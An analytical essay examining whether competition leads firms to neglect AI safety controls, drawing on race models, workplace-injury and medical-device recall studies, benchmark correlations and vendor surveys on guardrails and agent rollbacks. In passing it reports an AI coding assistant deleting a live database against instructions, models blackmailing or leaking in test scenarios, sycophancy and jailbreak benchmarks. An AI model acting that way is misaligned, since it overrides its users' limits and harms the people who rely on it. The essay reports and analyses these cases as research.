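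Askell and her co-authors say they are studying pessimistic scenarios in which the first company has at least a moderate advantage. Being first isn't always better, since a later entrant can learn from the leader's research and mistakes and may face clearer regulation. They expect companies to cooperate more readily if they trust each other, gain a lot from shared caution and lose a lot from shared carelessness. They also expect more cooperation if a company loses little by being the only cautious one and gains little by being the only careless one.

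Not all newer models predict a race to the bottom. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises one by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms can race indefinitely when the risk is low, but not when it is high. They find it harder to sustain a slower pace when capabilities are hidden, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* not knowing capabilities makes everyone safer. This is probably because the teams in the older model choose only once, while firms that interact repeatedly can respond to each other's restraint, but only if they can see it.

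Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 online participants, who played in pairs as companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate reward. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and a tie split the prize. Each Unsafe choice raised the probability that a winning or tied player would lose everything, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Races lasted nine rounds on average.

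A player who always chose Unsafe against a rival who always chose Safe would earn about 109 points on average in the group with a 10% maximum risk, and 12 points in the group with a 90% maximum risk. Always choosing Safe would earn 59 in either group. Yet participants in the 90% group often chose Unsafe. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. Their prediction about participants' general attitudes to risk also failed.

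They then looked for other patterns and found that players tended to copy their rivals. For a player who had just chosen Safe in a level race, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence for the "falling behind" in the title is weaker. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often after both had chosen Safe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

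The researchers found these patterns after their planned tests had failed, so someone needs to repeat the experiment with the new predictions stated in advance. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that people would have acted more safely without one. The game also left out harm to outsiders, which is the harm that most concerns critics of competition.

### Worker safety and survival in Oregon

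If careless firms tended to fail, competition would eventually remove them, whatever their managers believed. Mark Pagell and colleagues tested this idea for workplace injuries in *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival*, in *Management Science*. They followed more than 100,000 organisations in the US state of Oregon from 1989 to 2014 and counted one as surviving if it kept operating, even under new owners. They measured safety by disabling injury claims, in which a worker missed at least three days of work or was likely to be permanently disabled. Firms find it harder to hide injuries this serious.

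Organisations with claims survived up to 56% longer than those without, according to *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*, a summary from Fisher College of Business, at the university of John Gray, one of the researchers. Gray said most of the team had expected the opposite. The researchers accounted for industry, calendar year, growth, staff turnover and output per worker, though they had to use rough substitutes for some of these.

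The pattern was strongest among large, older organisations, so the firms with the most money to spend on safety had the least commercial reason to spend it. Organisations with more than 100 employees were more likely to survive with claims than without, unless claims exceeded about $9 million in a quarter, which hardly any firm would reach. Those with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing from having claims, and high claims were more likely to harm firms that were small, young or growing quickly.

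The researchers could not identify the cause. One explanation is that firms save money by neglecting safety. Rosbach reports in *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds* that the researchers believe fines can cost less than a safe workplace. But a firm that lasts longer also has more years in which someone can get injured. Unless an analysis compares firms of the same age and size at each point in time, some of the 56% could be due to firms having more claims because they survived longer. Injuries are also an imperfect measure of precautions, since a careless firm can avoid them by luck.

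For AI, the study is mainly evidence against the general assumption that markets punish unsafe firms. Oregon's employers faced safety inspectors and regulations at least as strict as the national standard. Their injured workers were on the premises, and a claims system recorded what had happened. A customer who loses money to a faulty agent may never find out why, so the firm could easily bear a smaller share of the loss than Oregon's employers did. On the other hand, a person who reviews an agent's work also catches errors that cost the firm money, whereas a guard on a saw does little for the quality of the timber. V may therefore be higher for many AI controls than for workplace safety. Earlier research by some members of the team found firms that were both safe and competitive, but they were not the norm.

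### What technology leaders report about speed

Surveys suggest that technology companies feel competitive pressure. EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports an online survey, conducted between 30 January and 17 February 2026, of 500 American leaders, from directors to chief executives, at technology firms with at least 5,000 employees. Of these, 85% said their organisation prioritised speed to market and repeated improvement, and managed regulatory and ethical risks as the technology evolved. The other 15% said theirs prioritised "exhaustive pre-launch vetting and total regulatory alignment".

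Few firms could honestly claim to do anything exhaustive or total, so the 85% must include many that test their products reasonably well. A preference for repeated improvement can also include careful monitoring after launch. The blog post *AI Safety Is Just Production Engineering* recommends this approach, so a team that followed it would belong with the 85%. More fundamentally, the leaders described a priority and did not report removing a control.

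Two other answers are closer to evidence of missing controls. The leaders said 52% of AI projects in their departments ran without formal approval or oversight, and 78% said adoption was outpacing their ability to manage the risks. But projects without oversight may never have had controls to drop, and executives can only estimate how many there are. EY also sells advice on AI governance, so it has an interest in finding a gap.

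The 2025 AI Governance Survey, which Gradient Flow (2025) ran from February to May that year, asked about obstacles more directly. It drew 351 responses, and most of the analysis covers the 316 people whose organisations were at least considering generative AI. The most common obstacle was pressure to put speed to market ahead of governance, which 45% of respondents and 56% of technical leaders (engineering managers to senior executives) named. Lack of budget was next at 34%, then lack of knowledge at 33%.

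The survey recruited these respondents through newsletters, industry partners and online advertising, and its sponsor, Pacific AI, works in AI governance. People who read a governance newsletter probably notice obstacles to governance more than most. The question covered policies and training as well as controls on running systems. Among technical leaders, who felt the most pressure to ship, 55% said their organisation monitored AI systems in production, compared with 48% of respondents overall. They may have known more about what their engineers did, but their answers don't suggest that pressure for speed had led them to abandon monitoring.

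Better evidence would come from cases where a firm had to choose between a control and revenue, as happened with ChatGPT and Grok. EY asked leaders who could make such decisions, and half said that the people in charge of AI governance or ethics could halt a high-priority or revenue-generating project on their own authority if it failed the firm's safety and ethical standards. Another 42% said a halt would need the board or chief executive to intervene or approve. Independent authority is close to the separation of jobs that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend, provided that the salary and promotion of the person who holds it don't depend on the launch. EY didn't report how many projects anyone had halted.

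## The case that reliability and safety only partly overlap

Some teams restricted their AI agents to make them work better, and the agents became more secure as a result. In Oregon, by contrast, employers with more injured workers tended to survive longer. A third view is that both results are normal, because firms pay for controls against failures that are quick, visible and costly to them, and spend too little on preventing others. If so, the engineers and the people who worry about competition are each right about some controls.

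A shop can have a strong financial reason to check its refund agent for some errors and little reason to check for others. Suppose a log reviewer costs $60,000 a year. If the reviewer looks for overpayments by the agent, the shop saves $200,000. If the reviewer looks for valid claims that the agent refused, the shop finds out that it owes customers $200,000. It has little reason to hire someone to catch wrongful refusals, because it would pay both the wages and the refunds, and gain only the business of customers who would otherwise have left. A shop that checks only for overpayments could still truthfully say in a survey that it monitors its agent.

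### Leveson's distinction

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed the theory behind this position. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. She concludes that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety."

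Leveson separates a system's mission, such as producing chemicals, from the constraints on how it does so, such as not poisoning the neighbours. Her example of a reliable but unsafe system is a chemical plant that makes its product without interruption while releasing toxic material into the surrounding area. A nuclear bomb can be safe but unreliable, because the best protections against accidental detonation also make it less likely to explode when someone wants it to.

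An engineer could reply that the plant's owner should write the constraint into the specification, so that a leaking plant fails its requirements and reliability includes safety again. This is logically sound, but safety then depends on who writes the specification. A shop will write down the limits it has reason to care about. If its refund policy is unfair, reviewers, monitoring software and input checks will all enforce it on the agent.

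Leveson believes that most software accidents begin with the specification. In a later column in Communications of the ACM, she wrote that she had seen hundreds of software-related accidents, and that none came from faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. A typical example, which she describes in the book, is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Engineers expected the spacecraft's legs to produce a spurious signal when they unfolded. The software treated that signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines while the craft was still descending. Testing the software against that specification would have found nothing wrong.

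Unlike spacecraft software, AI agents often disobey correct instructions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. A more reliable assistant would have been safer. The overlap between reliability and safety is therefore probably larger for today's agents than for the systems Leveson studied, though it should shrink as agents get better at following instructions.

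Agents are getting better at following company rules. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, partly on 26 simulated customer-service tasks for an airline. They checked whether each agent verified customers' identities, charged and refunded the right amounts, avoided unauthorised changes and resisted attempts to get around company policy. The most recent leading models broke these rules much less often than earlier ones, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. An airline would want all four rules for its own sake, so the improvement came where its interests and the public's largely coincide. The test could not detect harm from a bad company policy.

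Rabanser and colleagues calculate an agent's safety score as

1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of violations)

A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a moderate one 0.5 and a serious one 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a serious violation in 1% of tasks. The second agent would be less acceptable if the serious violation meant publishing customers' card details. Because averages can hide rare disasters, the researchers report safety separately from their overall reliability score. They also warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and accurate about its own confidence while pursuing goals its user did not intend.

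### Sorting controls by who notices and who pays

Two questions help to predict which controls a firm will buy: does the customer notice the failure, and who bears the loss? For the online shop, the answers might look like this:

| Control | Failure | Does the customer notice? | Who bears most of the loss? | Likely spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | The agent stops answering | Yes, within minutes | The shop | Enough |
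| Refund limit | The agent pays too much | Yes, but may not complain | The shop | Enough, if the shop tracks its losses |
| Human review of disputed refusals | The agent refuses a valid claim | Often | The customer | Some, if customers can easily shop elsewhere |
| Limits on access to personal data | The agent gives a customer's address to a stranger | Rarely | The customer | Too little |
| Screening for misuse | A fraudster uses the agent to write scam messages | No | People outside the shop | Too little |

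In the inequality V + q·s·L > c, the business a firm gains from a control (V) depends on whether customers notice the failure. The firm's share of the loss (s) can even be negative for wrongful refusals, because the shop keeps money it owes.

The engineers' case relies on controls that protect other people as a by-product. This is less likely to happen when the failures have nothing in common. For example, even the strictest refund limit will not catch a wrongful refusal.

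The evidence for the table's predictions is thin. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, agent builders named technical performance as their main challenge more often than compliance and user trust. This fits the predictions, but the question did not cover their spending. A better test would compare a firm's spending on several controls with the losses each one prevents, for the firm and for everyone else.

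### Medical devices without clinical studies

Medical devices offer evidence on whether companies can bring a product to market without an expensive check that mainly benefits other people. The check is clinical validation, in which a manufacturer tests a device on patients or existing patient data. Validation happens before launch, so it is not an operational control, but the incentives are similar. A hospital notices immediately when a scanner stops working, but might need a careful study to notice that the scanner's software misses slightly too many tumours.

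Nearly all AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) explains that this route requires a manufacturer to show "substantial equivalence" to an existing product. It does not require a prospective study of whether the device works in clinical use.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025) matched 950 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the agency's recall records. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls. Of all the recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general.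 Still, only about 3.4% of the devices were recalled in their first year.

Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of those from other companies (2.4 to 14.6). Public companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch sooner, which would support the argument about competition.

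Other explanations are possible. Lee and colleagues accounted for medical specialty and for whether clearance came before 2020, but not for sales. A large public company probably has more customers using each device, so someone is more likely to find a fault. Recalls are also a form of rollback, so a company that monitors its products well may recall more of them than one that doesn't. The researchers also took validation status from FDA summaries, which may omit studies that a company carried out.

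Hardware is another confounder. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices and found that manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of those that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of the software-only ones. A scanner can overheat or break for reasons unrelated to its AI, and Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware.

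In the newer study, 7.8% of devices without a clinical study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of devices with one. This threefold gap mostly disappeared once Ren, Zheng and colleagues accounted for hardware and many other characteristics. For a typical device with hardware and no reported problems, their model estimated the risk of recall within a year at 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely. However, the adjustment may go too far, because the model also accounted for problems that users and manufacturers had reported, some of which poor validation could have caused. Its design also pulls weak associations towards zero. Missing validation may well raise the risk of recall, but the size of the effect can't be determined from these studies.

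Of the 903 devices, 218 had no clinical study, and 201 of those had not been recalled by the end of August 2024. So manufacturers could launch without a clinical study and usually keep the product on sale. Some simple devices may not have needed such a study. For the others, the lack of a recall is weak evidence of safety, because a manufacturer won't recall a device for errors that nobody has detected.

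### Does a more capable model become safer?

Customers pay for more capable AI models. If safety always rose with capability, developers would supply it without a separate reason to do so. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this idea on the models of that time. They combined the results of 12 general-ability tests into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. They then compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, a standard test that is meant to measure some aspect of safety. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings match, and −100% means that one reverses the other. A higher score on a benchmark always means safer. The results included:

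| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to bypass safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
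| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

The 2024 paper "Safetywashing" found that about half of the safety benchmarks it examined closely tracked general capability. Its title refers to presenting general improvements as progress on safety. Accuracy, which users want anyway, improved with capability, but sycophancy, a fault that customers may enjoy, got worse.

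The result for weapons knowledge follows almost directly from what the benchmark measures, since a model that knows more biology will know more dangerous biology. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly argues that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can produce harmful outputs, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 could not. A developer can add safeguards against such outputs, but making the model more capable will not provide them.

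Developers have long since replaced the models in that study. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and measured capability with two knowledge tests. Models that scored higher on these tests did better at simulated retail customer service (a correlation of 60%), but were hardly any better at resisting jailbreaks (8%). They behaved worse in fictional scenarios that gave them a chance to blackmail someone or leak information (−44%).

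The last two results are not stable. When Wang and colleagues expanded the group to about 40 models, the correlation for jailbreaks rose to 34% and the one for blackmail and leaks weakened to −16%. Either change could be due to chance. The evidence is consistent with a partial overlap between reliability and safety, but it doesn't show that more capable models are generally more dangerous.

Safety benchmarks can also reward incompetence. AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama-3.1-8B got the highest safety score among 18 models, though it was one of the weakest on a test of scientific knowledge. On R-Judge, which asks a model to identify unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions, a program that always answered "unsafe" would outscore five of 21 models. A shop that chose its input filter by such a score could end up with one that blocked every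 customer's message.

### When harm to others becomes a cost to the firm

The main objection to this position is that a lawsuit or a newspaper story can turn someone else's loss into the firm's, and controls near the bottom of the table then start to pay for themselves. If that happened quickly and often, the engineers' position would be right about nearly all controls.

Research on pollution suggests that publicity alone has little effect. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) compared the market value lost by companies that had broken environmental laws with their legal penalties, and found that the two amounts were generally similar. If a company lost $20 million in value and expected to pay $19 million in fines, damages and clean-up costs, for example, at most $1 million of the loss could come from damage to its reputation. *Reputational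 penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) confirmed the result and found no significant average reputational loss in newer data either.

Polluters mostly harm people who are not their customers, so the comparison best fits the bottom row of the table. A shop that leaked its own customers' addresses might lose much more business. For harm to outsiders, though, the boundary seems to shift mainly through courts and regulators, and liability depends on whether someone can prove what happened. A shop that never checks for wrongful refusals saves the cost of checking and has less evidence to hand over if a customer sues.

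## Do controls help projects reach production and stay there?

Harm to outsiders is hard to count, but a firm knows which of its AI projects went live and which it later had to withdraw. If safety controls are ordinary good engineering, firms that use them should launch more projects and withdraw fewer. Vendors' reports from 2026 give large figures for both outcomes, but the figures seem to conflict. Firms with more controls launch many more projects, yet they are also more likely to have withdrawn one.

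### Twelve times as many projects

Databricks sells software that companies use to store data and build AI systems. Its January 2026 report, *State of AI Agents*, claims that companies using AI governance tools put more than 12 times as many AI projects into production as companies without them. It claims a nearly sixfold difference for evaluation tools, which test the quality of a system's output. Databricks sells both kinds of tool and calls governance "the precondition" for deploying agents at scale.

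The figures come from usage records from more than 20,000 Databricks customers, mostly between November 2024 and October 2025, so they don't depend on executives' memories. But these customers range from startups to more than 60% of the Fortune 500, and Databricks describes no adjustment for size. A bank with 50,000 employees will run more AI projects than a startup with 20, and it is also more likely to buy governance software, if only because its compliance department requires it.

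This selection effect could produce the whole result. Suppose that 100 large firms run 30 projects each, 100 small firms run one each, and the governance tool has no effect. If 95 of the large firms and five of the small ones use the tool, the 100 users run 2,855 projects (95 × 30 + 5 × 1). The 100 firms without it run 245 (5 × 30 + 95 × 1), so users run 11.7 times as many.

More generally, let N be the number of projects at a large firm, and suppose that a share a of large firms and a share 1 − a of small firms use the tool. The ratio between users and non-users is then

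(a·N + 1 − a) / ((1 − a)·N + a)

With N at 30, a useless tool gives these results:

| Large firms with the tool | Small firms with the tool | Projects at 100 users | Projects at 100 non-users | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1,550 | 1,550 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 20% | 2,420 | 680 | 3.6 |
| 88% | 12% | 2,652 | 448 | 5.9 |
| 95% | 5% | 2,855 | 245 | 11.7 |

So a slightly weaker link between size and use would also reproduce the figure for evaluation tools. The numbers of large and small firms are equal only to keep the arithmetic simple. If a tenth of the firms were large, the ratio in the bottom row would rise to about 18.

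A difference this large would make a real effect hard to detect. If the tool raised every user's output by 20%, the ratio in the bottom row would be 14. If it made users launch 20% fewer projects, the ratio would still be above nine, and a vendor could still advertise it.

Some evidence suggests that large firms are further ahead with controls. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a Vanson Bourne survey of 3,600 business decision-makers. Among companies with annual revenue between $500 million and $5 billion, 90% said they needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI, compared with 70% among companies above $5 billion. Databricks' customers include startups, so they vary in size far more than the companies in these two groups.

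Firms may also buy governance tools because they already have applications in production. Databricks describes governance as a layer that defines how data is used and sets guardrails and rate limits, which cap how many requests an application can send. A firm with 30 live applications needs such a layer to stop one team from using up everyone's budget, while a firm with one trial has little use for it.

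The timing makes this more plausible. The number of customers actively using AI Gateway, Databricks' governance product, grew sevenfold between January and October 2025, so at least six in seven of October's users were not using it in January. Many of them may have launched projects first and added the product afterwards. Databricks could check, because it presumably has records of when each customer switched the product on and when each project went live.

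Databricks also counts launches without accounting for how many projects each company started. A company that launches 12 of its 200 projects has a much worse record than one that launches its only project, but it would count as 12 times as productive. Shared access rules probably do save each new team some work, but they are unlikely to multiply a firm's output by 12.

### Successful firms and their habits

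Another approach is to compare the most successful firms with the rest, as the consulting firm McKinsey does in its yearly survey, most recently *The state of AI in 2026* (2026). According to ICT Business' *AI Adoption Outruns Financial Returns*, McKinsey defines AI high performers as organisations that attribute at least 5% of their operating profit to AI and call the value significant. About 6% of respondents qualify. They build human validation into AI processes more often than other respondents, as we would expect if the engineers are right.

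High performers also differ in many other ways. Nearly three-quarters say they have fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with about a quarter of the others. According to CX Today's *McKinsey's State Of AI*, the figures in the 2025 survey were 55% and 20%. A firm that rebuilds its claims department around an AI system has to decide where people check the results, so human validation may come with the redesign. The profit could come from the redesign, the checking or better managers.

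A practice can be common among successful firms even if most firms that adopt it don't succeed. In a group of 1,000 respondents with roughly these proportions, 60 would be high performers. Of those, 45 would have redesigned their workflows, compared with 235 of the other 940. So 16% of the respondents who had redesigned workflows would be high performers, compared with 2% of those who hadn't.

McKinsey's comparison concerns profit, and it relies on respondents' estimates of how much of that profit came from AI. A control could easily help a project launch without making it profitable. The study of deployed agents by Pan and colleagues is more relevant to production, but it gives no figure for abandoned projects to compare with the 68% of deployed agents that were limited to 10 steps.

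### Launching before the team is ready

Monte Carlo, a company that sells software for monitoring data and AI systems, found that many teams launch without controls, which suggests that controls are not a precondition for production. Its *Agents in Production* (2026) surveyed 260 AI engineering practitioners and leaders, from individual engineers to vice-presidents, at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Sekuj (2026), in *New Monte Carlo Research*, the company's announcement of the results, reports that two-thirds of organisations shipped agents before they were ready to support them. Nearly half of the engineers and architects were running agents in full production, and another 39% in limited production.

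Databricks's sales argument that controls are the way to reach production is hard to reconcile with Monte Carlo's argument that firms have neglected controls on the way there. Monte Carlo's result weakens the engineers' claim more, because an organisation that ships an agent too early has still reached production. The result also fits EY's poll of technology leaders, which found a preference for speed over exhaustive vetting.

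In Monte Carlo's study, though, "ready" is a judgement about support for the running system, such as incident response and runbooks (written instructions for dealing with a fault). A team might have tested its agent thoroughly, limited its permissions and put a reviewer on every large payment, but have nobody assigned to handle faults at weekends. Experienced engineers may also say they were not ready because they know how much can go wrong.

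Vanson Bourne's survey partly addresses whether teams that launched early had problems later. Of the firms that had deployed or expanded AI at speed, 46% reported security, privacy, regulatory or compliance problems, and 25% reported losing visibility, control or track of agents' permissions. Pogorelec takes this as a sign that companies that moved fast are losing track of their systems. That may be right, but the article gives no comparable figures for firms that moved slowly, so we can't tell from it whether speed made these problems more likely.

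### Why firms with mature guardrails report more rollbacks

The most detailed figures on what happens after launch come from Sinch, which sells messaging, voice and email systems that companies use to contact customers. In January 2026 it surveyed 2,527 decision-makers in ten countries, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were using or planning AI in customer communications. According to Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026), an independent panel company recruited the respondents and did not select them for being customers of any particular vendor.

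Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) reports that 62% of surveyed organisations, roughly 1,570, already had an agent live. Of these, 74% had rolled back or shut down an agent because of a governance failure. The figure was 81% among organisations that called their guardrails fully mature.

ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service* quotes two explanations from Daniel Morris, Sinch's chief product officer. One is that advanced firms are "seeing failures sooner" because they monitor their agents better. The other is that better governance has not solved the problem, since if it had, the firms with the most mature controls would have fewer rollbacks. A reader could easily conclude from this either that guardrails work or that they don't.

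The 74% average includes the firms with mature guardrails, so the rate among the other firms must be lower. It would be about 72% if a fifth of all firms called their guardrails fully mature, and 67% if half did.

A firm can only roll back a faulty agent if it notices the fault. If firms always withdraw an agent when they notice a serious fault, then

share of firms with a rollback = share with a faulty agent × share of those that notice

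Guardrails can raise the rollback rate even if they make faults slightly rarer, because they can also make faults much easier to spot. Suppose 90% of firms with mature guardrails have a faulty agent, and 90% of those notice the fault and roll the agent back. Their rollback rate is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If 95% of other firms have a faulty agent but only 76% of those notice and roll it back, their rate is 0.95 × 0.76, or 72%.

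The same two rates can also arise in a world where firms with mature guardrails have more faults:

| | Have a faulty agent | Notice it | Roll back | Keep running a faulty agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Guardrails help** | | | | |
| Mature guardrails | 90% | 90% | 81% | 9% |
| Other firms | 95% | 76% | 72% | 23% |
| **Guardrails do not help** | | | | |
| Mature guardrails | 95% | 85% | 81% | 14% |
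| Other firms | 85% | 85% | 72% | 13% |

The last column matters most to customers. If guardrails help as assumed in the top half of the table, firms without mature guardrails are more than twice as likely to leave a faulty agent running, even though their rollback record looks better. Sinch's survey measured only rollbacks, so its results can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

If firms withdrew agents only for real faults, at least 81% of firms with mature guardrails had launched a faulty agent. Even if every firm without mature guardrails had too, guardrails would have cut that share by at most 19 percentage points, which supports Morris's view that governance has not fixed the problem. But the question was whether a firm had ever had a rollback, so guardrails could have prevented most faults without changing the answers. A firm that went from ten serious faults to one would still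 have to answer yes.

Reported rollback rates seem to depend partly on who answers the survey. In Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026), 77% of technical leaders said their organisation had rolled back an agent, compared with 69% of business leaders. Technical leaders are probably just more likely to hear about a rollback, since it seems unlikely that they work at firms with much worse agents. The eight-point gap is slightly larger than the one between 74% and 81%, so if technical leaders were also more likely to call their guardrails mature, their greater awareness of rollbacks could explain part of Sinch's result.

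Firms with mature guardrails may simply run more agents, an explanation Morris did not mention. If each agent has an independent 35% chance of an eventual rollback, a firm with three agents has a 73% chance of at least one (1 − 0.65³), and a firm with four has an 82% chance. One extra agent is enough to produce a gap like Sinch's without any difference in faults or monitoring. Agents that have been live longer have also had more time to fail.

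Sinch's figures give this explanation some support. In financial services, each step up in guardrail maturity made an organisation twice as likely to be at the most advanced stage of deployment. In retail, the firms with the highest deployment rates also had the most mature guardrails. Better monitoring may still account for some of the gap. A fair comparison would count rollbacks per agent per year.

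The rollback rate also differed by region, at 63% in North America and 83% in Asia-Pacific. If firms in regions with high rollback rates were also more likely to describe their guardrails as fully mature, rollbacks and reported maturity would be correlated even if guardrails had no effect on agents.

### What the rollbacks were for

The most common reason for a rollback was exposure of customers' personal data, which 31% of firms with live agents cited. Another 22% cited hallucination (an agent confidently stating something false) or a risk to the brand. Firms evidently consider a leak serious enough to withdraw a product, which complicates the prediction that they spend too little on protecting personal data because customers rarely notice a leak. They may still have spent too little on prevention, since the agents were already live when the data got out.

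Regulators may be part of the reason. In France, 90% of organisations had rolled back an agent, and data exposure accounted for 42% of those rollbacks. Sinch attributes this to enforcement by CNIL, the French data protection authority. If so, enforcement has increased the share of the loss that firms bear themselves (s in the inequality), and firms have responded by rolling back agents. But Sinch did not test this explanation, and the same data protection law applies across the European Union.

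A further 16% gave lack of auditability as the reason, meaning they could not work out what had gone wrong. For these firms, the missing control caused the rollback. Suppose the online shop finds that its refund agent has paid out $3,000 too much, but it has no record of which policy passage the agent used. It can't correct the passage, so it has to switch off the whole agent. With a log, it could fix one document and keep the agent running. The 16% figure is good evidence for the engineers' claim, but only for logging.

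A rollback is also a control, and a firm that can withdraw an agent in ten minutes can risk launching it earlier. Sinch's question covered both rollbacks and shutdowns, so a firm that briefly returned to an earlier version could give the same answer as one that abandoned its agent for good. Temporary rollbacks may be common, since 98% of respondents planned to increase their AI investment.

Sinch's *Infrastructure is where the race gets decided* (2026) instead attributes the rollbacks mainly to the communications infrastructure underneath the agent, which is what Sinch sells. Its main evidence is a correlation of 0.52 between respondents' satisfaction with their infrastructure and their confidence in deploying AI, the strongest among 4,656 pairs of variables. But 75% of the respondents who were somewhat or very confident had experienced a rollback, about the same as the average. Satisfied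 customers of communications companies may feel more confident without having better agents.

A more relevant result comes from the Asia-Pacific region, where firms whose provider couldn't connect to AI platforms were three times as likely to have a communications failure. Poor connections could well cause failures, for instance by losing a customer's details when a conversation moves from chat to phone. Still, Sinch has a clear interest in blaming poor connections. It found that 91% of the firms that had rolled back an agent had considered or were considering a new provider.

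### Engineers' time

Controls also take up engineers' time, which is part of c in the inequality. Sinch's *The real cost of governance failures* (2026) reports that 84% of AI engineering teams spend at least half their time building guardrails and safety controls. Morris calls this a "guardrail tax" that slows organisations down. If a team has eight engineers who each cost $150,000 a year, half their time costs $600,000 a year.

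The 84% combines the 35% of respondents who said their team spent most of its time on guardrails with the 49% who said it split its time evenly between guardrails and improving the agent. Another 14% said their team spent most of its time on improvements, so one could equally report that 63% of teams spend no more than half their time on guardrails. Respondents chose between broad descriptions, and many were senior executives who probably don't know how their engineers spend a typical week.

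Sinch's examples of guardrails were rate limiting, masking personal data and retry logic. Retry logic repeats a failed request, such as one interrupted by a brief network outage, and almost any online service needs it, with or without AI. Masking personal data is much closer to a safety control in the sense of protecting other people. Sinch makes safety look like more work than it is by counting all of this together, but the grouping also illustrates the engineers' point that safety work and ordinary engineering are hard to separate.

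In Sinch's *Investing in trust isn't enough* (2026), 38% of teams with live agents spent most of their time on guardrails, compared with 29% of teams that had yet to launch. Sinch concludes that this work grows as a programme matures, because every new agent and channel needs more protection. That seems plausible, but the gap might also exist because teams that invest heavily in guardrails are more likely to launch, or because teams with a working agent have fewer features left to build.

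A team that gave up its guardrails would not save the whole $600,000, because its engineers would spend some of the freed time on repairs, complaints and restarting the agent. In Sinch's survey, 35% of respondents said the main business impact of a failed interaction was a sharp increase in work for human support staff, 34% named damage to reputation and customer trust, and only 9% named direct loss of revenue. These costs arrive later than the engineers' wages and come out of another department's budget, so a manager who cuts guardrail work could easily fall into the capability trap.

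### Tests that agents pass before they fail

Passing a test also doesn't guarantee that an agent will work in production. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August survey by the technology news site VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organisations test agents before deployment, 61% had seen at least one agent or AI feature pass its tests and then fail in front of customers within the previous year.

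VentureBeat also asked whether firms let agents change live systems based on automated tests alone, with no human approval. In July, 75% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said they already allowed this for some changes or were building towards it within a year, compared with 56% in August. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

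The 56% consists of the 32% of firms that already allow such changes, limited to certain low-risk agents or changes, and the 24% that are still building towards it. Firms may therefore have changed their plans more than their practice. Respondents could also change their plans easily, even after one bad week.

The samples were small. VentureBeat had 140 respondents in August, about 118 of them at organisations with autonomous agents. Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* gives the July figure as 108. The two samples were different groups of readers and panel members who chose to take part. Final purchasing decision-makers made up 44% of the July sample and 53% of the August one. The fall also appeared among these decision-makers alone, from 88% to 61%, so the change in their share of the sample doesn't explain it.

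July may have been the unusual month. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), an earlier survey of 157 enterprises, found that two-thirds allowed such changes or were building towards them. If the two surveys counted the same kinds of organisation, the share fell by 11 percentage points to 56%. A difference that large could arise by chance even between random samples of this size. The fall from July is too large to dismiss as chance, but several more months of results would be needed to show a trend.

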